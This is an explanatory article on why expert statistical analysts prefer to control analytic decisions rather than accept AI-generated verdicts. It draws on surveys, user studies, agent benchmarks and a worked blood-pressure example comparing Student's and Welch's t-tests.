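# Why expert analysts want control of statistical decisions and distrust automated conclusions

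## From a research question to a conclusion: the steps and what can be automated

A statistical analysis is a series of decisions that leads from a question about the world to a conclusion. For most of the history of statistical software, a person made those decisions and the program did the arithmetic. By late 2026, however, AI agents can take a question and a dataset and return a finished report. These agents are language models that plan, write and run code over many steps without instructions for each one. Expert analysts (people with statistical training and an established way of working) often welcome help with parts of an analysis but object to a system that runs all of it and produces the conclusion. The control they would give up depends on which decisions the analysis contains.

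### One question, from start to verdict

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether an exercise programme lowers blood pressure. It randomly assigns 50 patients to the programme and 50 to usual care, and later compares the two groups. *Hypothesis Formalization* (Jun, Birchfield and colleagues, 2021) divides this kind of work into four steps: turning the question into a statistical one, finding a model that can answer it, running the model in software, and interpreting the output. A finer division is more useful when a person and a machine share the work. Its steps are the research question, the quantity to be estimated, the variables and sample, the test or model, the estimate, the decision rule and the verdict.

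The question "Does the programme work?" is too vague to answer with a calculation. It could concern everyone who was offered the programme or only those who kept it up, after a month or after a year. Settling these details defines the quantity to be estimated, which statisticians call the estimand. The article *What Is Your Estimand?* urges researchers to state it in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. A proposal for university teaching, *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026), expresses the same idea in symbols. If P₀ is the true distribution of the population, the target is ψ₀ = Ψ(P₀), a number that anyone who knew P₀ could compute. An estimator is a method for approximating ψ₀ from a sample. For the clinic, the target might be the average difference in systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) after six months between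 patients offered the programme and patients not offered it. The data do not determine the target. As the textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, the same cancer records can be used to study survival, disease progression or how long treatment lasts.

Once the target is fixed, the analyst decides which recorded numbers will represent it and whose records to include. For example, the analyst must decide whether a patient's blood pressure is a single reading or the average of three, whether to keep patients who dropped out, and whether a reading of 300 is a medical emergency or a typing error. The result is a clean table with one row per patient, and someone who sees only the table cannot tell what choices produced it. The facts needed to make these choices are often missing from the data. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, gives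 the example of a person who asks an agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. The pattern might depend on a few days with very few steps. The person may have been inactive on those days or taken the watch off, and only the wearer knows which.

The next step is a statistical test, which measures how surprising the data would be if a given hypothesis were true. This is usually the null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect. A common test for two groups is the t-test, which compares the difference between their averages with the scatter within each group. A rank-based test uses only the order of the values, so a few extreme readings affect it less. The data alone do not determine which test is appropriate.

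Every statistical test relies on assumptions that must hold for its output to mean what it should. The ordinary t-test for two groups, for instance, assumes that the patients are independent of one another, which is false if the same patient appears twice under different numbers. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the assumptions concern how the analysis was conducted as well as the mathematics. One of them is that nobody looked at intermediate results to decide which analysis to present, which an analyst cannot confirm by inspecting the final output.

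### What the numbers mean

The clinic runs its t-test. The point estimate is the difference in average blood pressure, which is 5 points (millimetres of mercury) lower in the exercise group. Readings within each group have a standard deviation of 12, so the standard error of the difference is 12 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2.4. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary from one such trial to the next. Dividing 5 by 2.4 gives a test statistic of about 2.1.

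The p-value is 0.04. It is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption were correct, including the null hypothesis. If the programme did nothing and the other assumptions held, about 4 trials in 100 would show a gap of 5 points or more in either direction. The p-value is not the probability that the programme does nothing, because it is calculated by assuming that the programme does nothing.

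The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 9.8 points. Greenland and colleagues describe it as the range of effect sizes that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. A true effect of 3 points fits these data well enough, but one of 12 points fits badly. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over many valid uses of the method, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

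So far the clinic has estimates but no answer. A decision rule, set in advance, converts the estimates into "supported" or "not supported". The usual rule is to conclude "supported" if the p-value is below a significance threshold, most often 0.05, so 0.04 passes. A false positive is a conclusion of "supported" for a programme that has no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in at most 5 of every 100 trials of such programmes, provided the assumptions hold. A false negative is a conclusion of "not supported" when the effect is real. If the clinic had enrolled only 10 patients in each group, it would have had a more than 80% chance of missing a true drop of 5 points.

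*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces the p-value and the significance threshold to rival theories. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of evidence in a particular case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule of behaviour that would control the long-run error rate, whatever the truth in any single case. In everyday practice, people combine the two approaches and misinterpret the results. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent errors in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers, so an analyst who asks for the p-value instead of just whether the result is significant may still misinterpret it.

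The verdict is the final sentence, "The programme lowers blood pressure." Someone who reads only that sentence cannot tell whether the likely benefit is 0.2 points or 9.8. If the clinic had decided that a drop of less than 2 points would not justify the cost, and had required an interval entirely above 2, the same estimates would have produced "not supported". The American Statistical Association has warned against basing a scientific conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, as Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reported.

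In real analyses, later steps also affect earlier ones. Jun and colleagues describe a census researcher who wants to know how sex relates to income and suspects that race and education play a part. The researcher plans a model in which these factors can modify one another's effects. The software warns that the calculation has not converged, meaning that it has not reached a stable answer. The researcher removes the interactions, and the model runs. But the researcher wanted to learn how sex and race interact, and a model without interactions cannot show that. The technical fix has changed the research question. A person doing the work can notice this and go back, but in a finished report the change might take up one line or be left out.

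### Three kinds of help

A system can assist at any of these points, in quite different ways. In the simplest case, it carries out a step the analyst has chosen, such as running a t-test. It can also suggest an alternative. For example, it might detect a few extreme readings and propose a rank-based test, which the analyst can accept or reject. Or it can pick the test, apply the rule and report a conclusion itself.

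*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes a pure case of the last arrangement, an experiment in which each agent received a hypothesis, a dataset and the quantity to estimate. The agent decided how to clean the data and handle missing values, and it chose the control variables and the estimator. It had to report the hypothesis as supported or not supported, and "not supported" also covered inconclusive or contradictory evidence. A reader who saw only that label could not distinguish a programme that doesn't work from a trial too small to show whether it does.

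These arrangements give the analyst different ways to object. An analyst can reject a suggested test on its merits, before any result could influence the decision, whereas an analyst who is given a conclusion already knows the result and has to reconstruct the analysis to dispute it.

### Five levels of automation

Research on data science work measures the same thing on a scale. In *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) adapted scales for self-driving cars and for automation in general, then used the result to survey 217 practitioners. Most wanted a level near the middle of the scale. The paper's text is inconsistent in how it labels L2 and L3, and one passage swaps them. The definitions below come from its appendix and match its main table. The right-hand column applies them to the clinic's choice of test.

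| Level | Who decides and who acts | In the blood-pressure trial |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | A person performs the task | The analyst picks the test and works it through |
| L1, human-directed automation | The system may offer automated functions; a person selects the method and settings before anything runs | The analyst picks a t-test and the software runs it |
| L2, system-suggested, human-directed automation | The system decides on methods, settings or actions; a person approves or changes them before anything runs | The system proposes a rank-based test and waits |
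| L3, system-directed automation | The system runs on its own and reports progress and results; a person can step in at any time | The system starts the rank-based test and the analyst may stop it |
| L4, full automation | The system decides everything and runs; no person is in the loop | The clinic receives the result |

The most important boundary for control is between L2, where nothing happens until a person agrees, and L3, where the work goes ahead unless a person objects. To object in time, someone has to be watching and understand what they see.

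L1 corresponds closely to carrying out a chosen step, and L2 to suggesting an alternative. The upper levels correspond less closely to delivering a verdict, because Wang and colleagues apply the scale to one stage of a project at a time. A system could clean the data at L4 and produce a table with no conclusion. Wang and colleagues also built the scale for machine learning, which usually produces a predictive model. None of their ten stages is the choice of a hypothesis test, so applying the scale to that choice goes slightly beyond its intended use. For any tool, one needs to know both the level at each step and whether the output is an estimate or a verdict.

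### What AI agents can now do unaided

Earlier automated machine learning (AutoML) searched for the best predictive model but mostly assumed that someone had already cleaned the data. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AutoML with newer data agents, which inspect the files, run code, and use the results to choose the next action. These agents can therefore work on every step of an analysis.

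They can do so cheaply and in large numbers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes an experiment in which 150 agents received the same ten years of trading records for one US stock fund, about 7 billion rows, and six hypotheses about market quality. Each agent worked alone and delivered a report, its code and a file of estimates. The experiment, including two later rounds of revision, took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Gao and Xiao modelled it on a human study that took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work.

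Rebuilding somebody else's analysis from a description is harder still. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce the analyses in 324 finance papers. For 304 of them, the agents found neither data nor code from the original authors and had to reconstruct the dataset from the text and the source databases. Among the papers that reported an effect in a stated direction, the agents reproduced 128 of 305 main estimates, or 42%. When they found the original authors' data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18.

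The agents did not cause all of the shortfall, since the databases have changed since publication, some sources needed substitutes, and a paper can be wrong or leave out details a reader would need. In 141 of the 163 failures where a comparison was possible, the number of observations was off by more than 1%. The trouble therefore often shows up at the link between target and test, where someone decides whose records to include. The agents also made mistakes in the analysis code. Separate auditing agents found critical errors in the code for 49 papers on first inspection. Repairs removed all of those errors, but 69 papers still had serious problems at the end.

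*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that tests the later steps directly. Each of its 425 tasks supplies a scientific question and a dataset. The agent has to choose a test, run it, report a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the right decision on 92.9% of the easier tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones. When the p-value also had to be close to that of the reference analysis, the scores fell to 64.7% and 30.5%. So on the harder tasks, nearly half of the correct decisions came with a p-value that was not close to the reference. Some of those p-values may come from another defensible method, since Miao and colleagues accept that several can suit one task. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

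In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to its purity. It identified a few extreme values in the data but ran a linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant association that those points had produced. A rank-based test showed no association. Zhou and colleagues call this a silent failure, meaning that the code runs without an error but gives a wrong answer.

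Even the first step, choosing the research question, can be automated. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly chose its own question and worked from it to a revised paper, with no research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of a specialist workshop but rated their novelty low.

Agents are much less practised at asking the user for facts that the files do not contain. In October 2026, Zhu reviewed 60 data-analysis systems and found seven with documented interaction with the user that examines assumptions, questions whether a method is appropriate or guards against a misleading result. Other systems may do this without documenting it, and in some of the seven it is an optional mode. An agent that does not ask whether the watch was worn on the days with few steps will analyse them all as inactive days.

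## What analysts accept and what they refuse

Statisticians objected to automated analysis decades before AI agents could do it. The evidence about what they want instead comes from a few demonstrations, one fairly large survey and some small laboratory studies. In most of it, experts want to keep control of the decisions, but some of them also ask for much more automation than they have.

### REX and the 1991 forum

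In the 1980s William Gale and Daryl Pregibon of AT&T Bell Laboratories built REX (Regression EXpert), a program that applied rules drawn from specialists, known as an expert system. It dealt with regression, the standard way of fitting a line that relates one variable to others. The ordinary method goes wrong easily. Gale's *Statistical applications of artificial intelligence and knowledge engineering* gives the examples of a single point far from the rest, which pulls the line towards itself, and data that follow a curve, which no straight line can summarise. Once somebody had chosen regression, REX used tests and plots to look for violated assumptions, then tried to correct them, for example by transforming a variable. Violations can interact, so Gale considered the order of the corrections one of the hard problems.

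According to *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (1986), a Bell Labs abstract, a system like REX was meant to help "statistically naive users" with routine analyses. These users could not safely use the software of the time because they did not know how real data differ from the textbook or what to do about it. REX never reached its intended users. Gale wrote that the programs he discussed, including REX, were not even prototypes and had done no more than show that the idea was feasible.

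*(Back to) The Future of Statistical Software #futureofstats* (Peng, 2013) quotes Pregibon's account of the reactions to REX, which he gave at a 1991 US National Research Council forum on statistical software. His first lesson was that statisticians wanted more control. They watched over his shoulder and immediately disliked what they saw, because they would have done the analysis differently. Non-statisticians loved REX and wanted less control. Pregibon added that "they wanted answers" rather than the system itself.

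This is one developer's recollection of informal demonstrations. Pregibon gave no numbers, and nobody in either group was using REX for their own work. It is also unclear whether the statisticians objected to the particular choices in REX, which a better program could fix, or to a program making the choices at all.

Pregibon thought few of the criticisms of automated data analysis were legitimate. Most of them claimed that nobody could automate the "art" of data analysis, yet statisticians were happy to put the same expertise into textbooks. Peng guesses that the difference is that a textbook remains somewhat abstract, while software is entirely concrete. A simpler difference is that the reader of a textbook still decides what to do with the advice.

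The forum transcript, the National Research Council's *Afternoon Discussion* (1991), contains a better argument for the sceptics. Keith Muller pointed out that people who consult a statistician are often asking the wrong question of their data. He considered this problem insoluble and thought it might explain why so many statisticians had been cynical about expert systems from the beginning. Pregibon strongly agreed. In his own talk, he had considered only the expertise needed after the decision to run, say, a regression, and had said that the most interesting things statisticians do probably come earlier. A program limited to those later steps can carry out the analysis correctly even when the question is wrong.

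Forrest Young, another participant, proposed something between full automation and no help. Software should keep all its options open to the user and point out which ones some expert would consider reasonable at each step. Users should never think the recommended step is their only choice. On the scale that Wang and colleagues later drew up, this is close to L2, where the system proposes and a person approves. However, Young was thinking mainly of relatively new users and did not present the idea as a concession to experts. A participant from the US Army noted that two statistical packages could already suggest the next small step. Pregibon replied that their makers had probably recognized the value of this approach before he did, and that this was why they had succeeded where he had not.

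William DuMouchel, also at the forum, would have given users even more control. He thought the best thing a software company could do was supply tools for users to build their own expert systems, suited to the kind of data they usually see. Users would still automate their analysis, but with rules they wrote themselves.

One vendor's experience fits Pregibon's account. Eric Stellwagen of Business Forecast Systems told the forum that most of his clients took the program off the shelf once a month, made a sales forecast and put it back, and he never heard from them. The complaints came from people who used the company's most sophisticated product every day and found that it lacked a test or technique they wanted.

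### What data workers asked for in 2020

Wang and colleagues provide the largest set of numbers on how much automation people who work with data want. In May 2020 they posted a questionnaire for seven days in data science chat channels at one multinational technology company, and also sent it to teammates and friends there. Of the 239 people who answered, 22 did not qualify, for instance because they had never worked on a data science project. Only 75 of the remaining 217 completed the whole survey.

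Respondents marked which of ten project stages they had worked on, and for each one gave the level of automation they used now and the level they would prefer in future. Most currently worked at L0, with no automation. On average across the stages, 22% preferred L0 or L1, 42% preferred L2, 22% preferred L3 and 14% preferred full automation (L4). So nearly two thirds wanted nothing to run until a person had chosen or approved it (L0 to L2), while more than a third would accept a system that acts first (L3 or L4).

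Wang and colleagues conclude that users' needs don't justify automating a whole project. Their respondents did, however, want far more automation than they had. Someone who moves from L0 to L2 does much less manual work but keeps the power to refuse.

The averages conceal large differences between roles.

| Role | Preferred levels | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists, expert and occasional | Mostly L2 and L3 | A few wanted L4 for technical stages such as model building |
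| Engineers who prepare data and run models in production | Human involvement at most stages; L3 for model building | A majority wanted L4 for putting a model into service |
| Domain experts | L3 or L4 at most stages | L4 for model building, much less automation for gathering requirements |
| Non-technical supporting roles | L3 or L4 at most stages | Much less automation for gathering requirements |

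People in every role agreed that the first stage, in which a team defines the problem, should stay fairly manual. They also wanted less automation at the last stage, when someone uses the results to make a decision. They wanted the most automation in the technical stages in between, especially for building models, deploying them and deriving new input variables from the raw ones. Applied to a statistical analysis, this means people were most willing to automate the computation and least willing to automate choosing the question and deciding what follows from the answer.

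People want control over the part of the work they know. A domain expert, such as a medical specialist who works with data scientists, would let a system build the model without any human involvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that such experts don't need to understand the details of model building as long as they get an explanation. But the same specialist would resist full automation of the requirements, because setting them draws on the specialist's own knowledge. Pregibon saw this contrast between different people, but one person can also hold both attitudes.

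The finding about model building probably rests on few answers, though, because the questionnaire covered only stages that a respondent had worked on, and domain experts mostly worked on the early ones. The whole sample came from one company and leaned towards technical staff. Wang and colleagues did not ask why people preferred the levels they chose, so the preferences may reflect something other than expertise. Some respondents may have worried about their jobs, since Wang and colleagues mention elsewhere that this kind of automation may threaten data workers' jobs. Unfamiliarity could also play a part. In earlier interviews that they cite, 30 professional data scientists welcomed help from an automated system but did not expect to trust its models as much as a human colleague's, and none had ever used such a system.

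The questionnaire also asked about explanations. For every stage, expert data scientists most often rated them extremely important. Across all roles, people most wanted to know how confident the system was in its choice. They wanted the most explanation for deriving variables and putting models into service, even though they also wanted high automation at those stages.

### Thirteen analysts and a hidden assistant

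In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) watched what analysts did when suggestions appeared on the screen while they worked, rather than using a questionnaire to ask what they thought they would like. The study used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which participants believe they are using a machine but a hidden person operates it.

Gu and colleagues chose 13 analysts from 60 volunteers, taking only people who rated themselves at least 4 out of 5 in both programming and statistics. They were five doctoral students, four master's students, a professor, a research scientist, a data scientist and a postdoctoral researcher. Each had about 75 minutes to analyse a real dataset and answer whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty-nine teams had analysed the same question in an earlier study, so the researchers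 knew many of the defensible ways to approach it. They told the participants that a football league would use the results to decide whether to pay for bias training, and that their conclusions had to hold under other reasonable assumptions.

The hidden operator sat in another room and could see the analyst's screen and hear the analyst talk. The operator drew on 32 suggestions written in advance and used ChatGPT to produce others during the session, sometimes correcting its output by hand. The suggestions appeared in a panel beside the analyst's notebook (a document that mixes code, results and notes), usually with a reason and some code to copy. Only the analyst made changes to the analysis.

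Gu and colleagues distinguish execution help, such as code for a step the analyst has already chosen, from planning help, which raises a decision the analyst might make differently. A planning suggestion might be to control for a player's age, to average two raters' scores of skin tone, or to use a Poisson model because the outcome is a count. Each analyst saw about 12 suggestions, of which about 10 concerned planning. Some planning suggestions were only background reading or comments on results. Analysts adopted 47 (52%) of the 91 they could have built into an analysis.

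Twelve of the 13 analysts noted that planning suggestions often presented ideas they had not considered. One had not noticed that the skin-tone rating combined two people's judgments. Another, while busy with models, received a suggestion to convert the birthday column into an age, accepted it, and admitted that the idea might otherwise have come much later or not at all. These experienced analysts accepted advice on the substance of an analysis, so their preference for control cannot be a simple refusal of help.

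The adoption figure still needs careful interpretation. Eight of the 13 analysts liked suggestions that matched what they already meant to do, and one remarked that the assistant "somehow knew that I was going to do this". Some of the 47 suggestions therefore saved typing without changing anyone's mind. The operator also offered each analyst fewer suggestions of a kind that the analyst had been ignoring. Without this adjustment, the adoption rate would presumably have been lower.

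Timing strongly affected how analysts received suggestions. Nine felt that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at another moment. Analysts who were concentrating on one step ignored good advice about another, sometimes without reading to the end. They were more open to suggestions that differed only slightly from what they were already doing, as the birthday example shows. Help with execution had fewer of these problems. All 13 analysts appreciated it, and they criticized it only occasionally, when it came too late or did something they had not intended.

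Most analysts understood most of the suggestions, but five found some too basic and six found some beyond their statistical background. Of those six, three ignored the unfamiliar suggestions, two spent time on them and stayed confused, and one considered looking for an explanation elsewhere. Suggesting an alternative gives analysts control only if they can judge it. One doctoral student found a justification "very convincing" but admitted that their statistical knowledge wasn't fresh enough to tell whether the approach was sound.

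Analysts disagreed most about comments on results, in which the assistant interpreted the output of a model the analyst had just run. Of the assistant's suggestions, these came closest to a verdict. One professor, described by Gu and colleagues as a statistics professor in the text but listed under public policy in their table of participants, found the comments useless. He complained that they did not tell him whether the results were good or bad, "which I knew already". A research scientist and a doctoral student were neutral. The six who liked the comments included all four master's students. This split could be chance with so few participants, but the reactions to REX followed the same pattern.

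Four of the analysts wanted the assistant to take more initiative. One, a doctoral student, wanted it to learn the student's usual workflow and run it unasked, fitting a series of regressions with different variables and drawing a histogram for each. Another proposed a lazy mode, in which the assistant would build things and add them to the notebook, and a control mode, in which it would stay silent until called.

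The first of these requests is to automate a routine the analyst has designed, and the second is for a switch the analyst controls. Neither would have the assistant decide whether referees are biased. But the same doctoral student also wanted suggestions for a whole analysis plan, given the outcome variable and the structure of the data, which goes well beyond delegating the typing. A different participant, who complained of turning into a "clicking machine" instead of an analytical thinker, still said the autopilot was welcome. People who like having the choice may or may not check what they accept.

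Gu and colleagues did not test a system that ran the whole analysis and delivered a conclusion, so their study shows what analysts do with suggestions but cannot show that they prefer suggestions to conclusions. The human operator's judgment also made the assistant better at timing its suggestions than software of that period would have been.

### Whose recommendations analysts follow

An analyst who resists a suggestion may be objecting to the advice or to the adviser. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) tried to separate the two by offering advice of the same quality under different labels. Their 87 participants, recruited through a US university, had a dataset on online shoppers with 33 columns and had to pick 5 to 15 that would help explain sales revenue, for a report to an imaginary boss. Four of the five groups could ask for up to ten suggested columns,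 one at a time, and in each group seven of the ten were relevant and three were not. One group believed that the suggestions came from an AI model, another from a respected human expert, and a third from a group of analysts in their own organisation. A fourth group saw no source, and the fifth got no suggestions.

The named source of a suggestion affected how much people checked it. Narechania and colleagues counted clicks and other interactions with the suggested columns before and after each suggestion. The median increase was 31 when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, 14 for an expert and 12.5 for a group of analysts. The difference between the AI and the group was statistically significant. The label had less effect on the final choice. People chose a median of 9 columns with advice labelled as coming from an AI or an expert, 7 with advice from the group and 6 with no advice.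 Those given advice with no named source chose the most, with a median of 10.5.

Participants also asked the supposed AI for help more often than they asked the supposed expert (a median of five times against three), and reported relying on it slightly more. Yet they later felt more regret about using it, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, against 2 for both human sources. Although they checked the AI's advice more closely, they still used it, which doesn't fit well with a simple account in which people reject machine advice.

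The participants were mostly under 35, more than half came from computer science, and each condition had only 17 or 18 of them. Nobody had to choose a statistical method. The advice also came without the reasons a real expert would normally give, and some participants complained about this. Their comments slightly favored human advisers, and one participant said colleagues might be more useful than a famous outsider because they know how the business runs and what its executives care about. Pregibon had called this kind of knowledge context, and found it the hardest part to build into software.

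*Why is Regularization Underused?* (Thiel, Baumeister and colleagues, 2026) examined a recommendation to change statistical method. Regularization is a family of techniques that limit the complexity of a model so that it does not fit the noise in the data. Statisticians have recommended it for years and standard software includes it, but many analysts do not use it. The 606 participants all analysed data at work at least once a month. Each read a short explanation of regularization with two examples. One group then read that researchers in many disciplines increasingly recommend it. A second group read that leading journals strongly recommend it and that some are considering rejecting papers that wrongly leave it out. A third read that leading statistical experts strongly recommend it. A control group read no recommendation.

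None of the recommendations, including those from experts, raised trust in the method or the intention to use it. The only significant difference Thiel and colleagues found was that the expert group reported less trust than the control group. A member of the expert group had a 46% chance of reporting more trust than a person drawn from all four groups combined, counting a tie as half, compared with 55% for a member of the control group. The gap is small, and the study made several comparisons based on a single reading of a few sentences, so this is not enough to conclude that expert recommendations reduce trust.

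The belief that regularization would be easy to apply had the strongest link to an intention to use it of all the attitudes measured (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Expecting a benefit for one's own analyses was also linked to that intention, as was knowing people who use the method or expect one to use it. These are correlations among answers given at one sitting, so people who already planned to use regularization may have rated everything about it more highly. The participants were a broad group of people who analyse data, recruited online, and most held a bachelor's degree or less.

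The results still help to explain the adoption rate in the Wizard-of-Oz study. Gu and colleagues' analysts received suggestions about the dataset in front of them, often with a reason and working code, so the suggestions were easy to try. They adopted about half. Thiel and colleagues' participants received only a general endorsement of a method and had to imagine how it would apply. A system will probably have more success getting an expert to consider a rank-based test if it shows the extreme readings and supplies the code than if it says that statisticians recommend the test.

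### Evidence since AI agents arrived

No published study appears to have given expert analysts the same problem under all three arrangements: control of each step, suggested alternatives, and an automated verdict. Seeing the whole pattern requires combining studies that each cover part of it, with different people and tasks.

One reason for the gap is that developers have seldom asked users what they want. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found many systems that automated the entire analysis and let users only agree or disagree with a recommendation at the end. None of the studies behind those systems had investigated what users wanted, and the designers had assumed that people would like to receive recommendations after the analysis.

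*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Twenty people used two AI assistants for data tasks in a spreadsheet and design tasks in a drawing program. One assistant tried to complete the whole task from a typed request. The other automated only trivial or repetitive steps, guided users through the rest with pictures, and let them correct its interpretation before anything ran. Participants completed more tasks with the guided assistant and rated it higher for control, usefulness and learning the software. The automatic assistant saved time on simpler visual tasks, and some participants, particularly men with a background in computer science, valued it for that.

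The comparison provides limited evidence about control because the automatic assistant sometimes failed. For instance, it coloured a whole sheet when the user wanted only the high values in one column coloured. Khurana and colleagues accepted such failures because they wanted to imitate the commercial products of the time. Participants who preferred guidance may therefore have preferred it because it worked. The group also mixed novices with experts, and nobody had to choose a statistical test. Some participants found the guidance too detailed for tasks they already knew, which suggests that experts can feel held back by step-by-step help as well as by full automation.

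In an earlier experiment, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), eighteen people analyzed data with an ordinary chat assistant and with two versions that broke the work into editable assumptions, plans and code. They reported significantly more control with the editable versions and found it easier to step in and make corrections. The AI wrote the analysis in all three versions, so the results show how people supervise a delegated analysis but not whether they would choose to delegate it.

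*I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), a study of how data workers report their findings, also shows a line between drafting and deciding. Four of its ten participants valued AI for producing drafts or bringing out insights quickly, especially under time pressure. Five wanted to control which elements went into a summary while still using the AI's structure. They connected authorship with professionalism and responsibility. Having their name on the result is a reason to want control even if the AI's draft is good.

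Zhu describes CellVoyager, an agent that analyses data on individual cells. It had compared cells with one another, and experts asked for a comparison of donors instead. Thousands of cells may come from a handful of people, and cells from one person resemble each other, so treating every cell as an independent observation can make weak evidence look overwhelming. The experts objected to this one decision, which they could see and identify, and did not ask for the agent to be switched off. If they had been told only that the groups differed, they could have objected only to that conclusion.

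Mathematics is a useful comparison because a machine can check the finished work. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), 31 people answered questions about using AI to prove theorems and to translate proofs into a form that a program such as Lean can verify. Most preferred that AI not fully automate mathematics, and respondents generally wanted to keep high-level control, although they disagreed about where AI should help. Fear of wrong proofs cannot be the whole explanation if a program will catch them. Some respondents wanted people to keep steering the work, and others wanted to keep a human role in the creative parts. Analysts could want the same things. The comparison is imperfect because a proof checker cannot confirm that a theorem was the right one to prove, and statistics has no equivalent of Lean for checking a conclusion about the world.

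It is hard to tell how long this preference will last, because both main studies, the 2020 survey and the Wizard-of-Oz experiment, predate today's agents. A more recent survey of 289 people about everyday and working life, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), found that they trusted AI agents working alone (an average rating of 3.02) less than human workers (3.41) or teams of humans and AI (3.43). People who trusted the agent more also wanted more automation, by about half a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of trust, other things being equal. The respondents were not specialist analysts, and a correlation across people does not show that any one person will want more automation as their trust grows. If the link does hold for analysts, though, some who chose L2 in 2020 would choose L3 today. Wang and colleagues expected that their findings might change as the technology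 spread.

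## Choosing a statistical test

Analysts keep control partly because they sometimes know something about the data that a program cannot find out, and better software would not change that. Choosing a test depends partly on the numbers in the table, which a program can handle at least as well as a person. It also depends on how somebody collected those numbers, which the table may not record.

### Two t-tests on the same data

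Suppose the clinic from the blood-pressure example could take only 10 patients on its exercise programme (group A) and gave usual care to 40 (group B). After six months, average pressure is 5 points lower in group A than in group B. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings spread around their group's average, is 12 in group A and 5 in group B.

The ordinary t-test for two groups is called Student's t-test. It divides the difference between the averages, d, by the standard error of that difference, and assumes that the true scatter is the same in both groups:

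t = d / (sₚ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where sₚ² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and s₁ are the size and standard deviation of group A, and n₂ and s₂ are those of group B. The pooled variance, sₚ², is a weighted average of the two squared standard deviations. For the clinic it is (9 × 144 + 39 × 25) / 48 = 47.3, which gives a standard error of 2.43.

Welch's t-test lets each group keep its own scatter:

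t = d / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The standard error is now √(14.4 + 0.625) = 3.88. To turn t into a p-value, both tests also need the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information lies behind the estimate of scatter. Student's test uses n₁ + n₂ − 2 = 48. Welch's uses an approximation:

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

| Test | Standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
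|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | 2.43 | 2.06 | 48 | 0.045 | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| Welch's | 3.88 | 1.29 | 9.8 | 0.23 | −3.7 to 13.7 |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, Student's test leads to "supported" and Welch's to "not supported".

Most of the gap comes from the pooled variance. Group B has more patients, so its small variance gets 39/48 of the weight. Student's test then applies the pooled value of 47.3 to both groups, although the variance in group A is 144. Group A accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, contributing 14.4 of the 15.0 under the square root in Welch's standard error. This is also why Welch's degrees of freedom are close to 9, the number that group A's ten patients would give alone. The lower degrees of freedom matter much less than the standard error, since a t of 1.29 on 48 degrees of freedom would still give a p-value of 0.20.

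Student's test does not always err in this direction. If the group of 40 had the larger scatter, Student's p-value would be about 0.21 and Welch's about 0.05. With 25 patients in each group, the two formulas would give the same t. With the clinic's group sizes, true standard deviations of 12 and 5, and normally distributed (bell-shaped) readings, Student's test would give a p-value below 0.05 about one time in five even if the programme did nothing.

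Welch's test is the better choice here, and it performs almost as well as Student's when the scatter is equal, so an analyst could use it every time. Software that runs Welch's test by default therefore solves this problem without an expert. The t-test function in R, a language for statistics, does this, but the one in SciPy, a Python library, runs Student's by default. On the same data, R's default gives a p-value of 0.23 and SciPy's gives 0.045.

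Welch's test allows for the extra scatter but does not explain it, so an expert would probably still want to know why the scatter differs. Random assignment tends to produce groups that start out similar. A standard deviation of 12 after six months could mean that exercise helped some patients a lot and others not at all, in which case the average describes few of them well. It could also mean that one of the ten readings is a typing error.

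### Ten readings from five people

Now suppose a nurse mentions that only five patients took part in the programme, each with two readings. The table has ten rows for group A and no column identifying the patient.

Both formulas divide the variance of group A by 10, as if the group held ten independent readings. But someone with high blood pressure will usually have a high reading both times, so a second reading adds less information than a reading from somebody new. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two readings (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the variance of the group's average is σ²(1 + ρ)/10, where σ² is the true variance of a single reading. Both tests leave out the factor (1 + ρ) and calculate the degrees of freedom as though ten people had taken part, so neither 0.045 nor 0.23 is a valid p-value.

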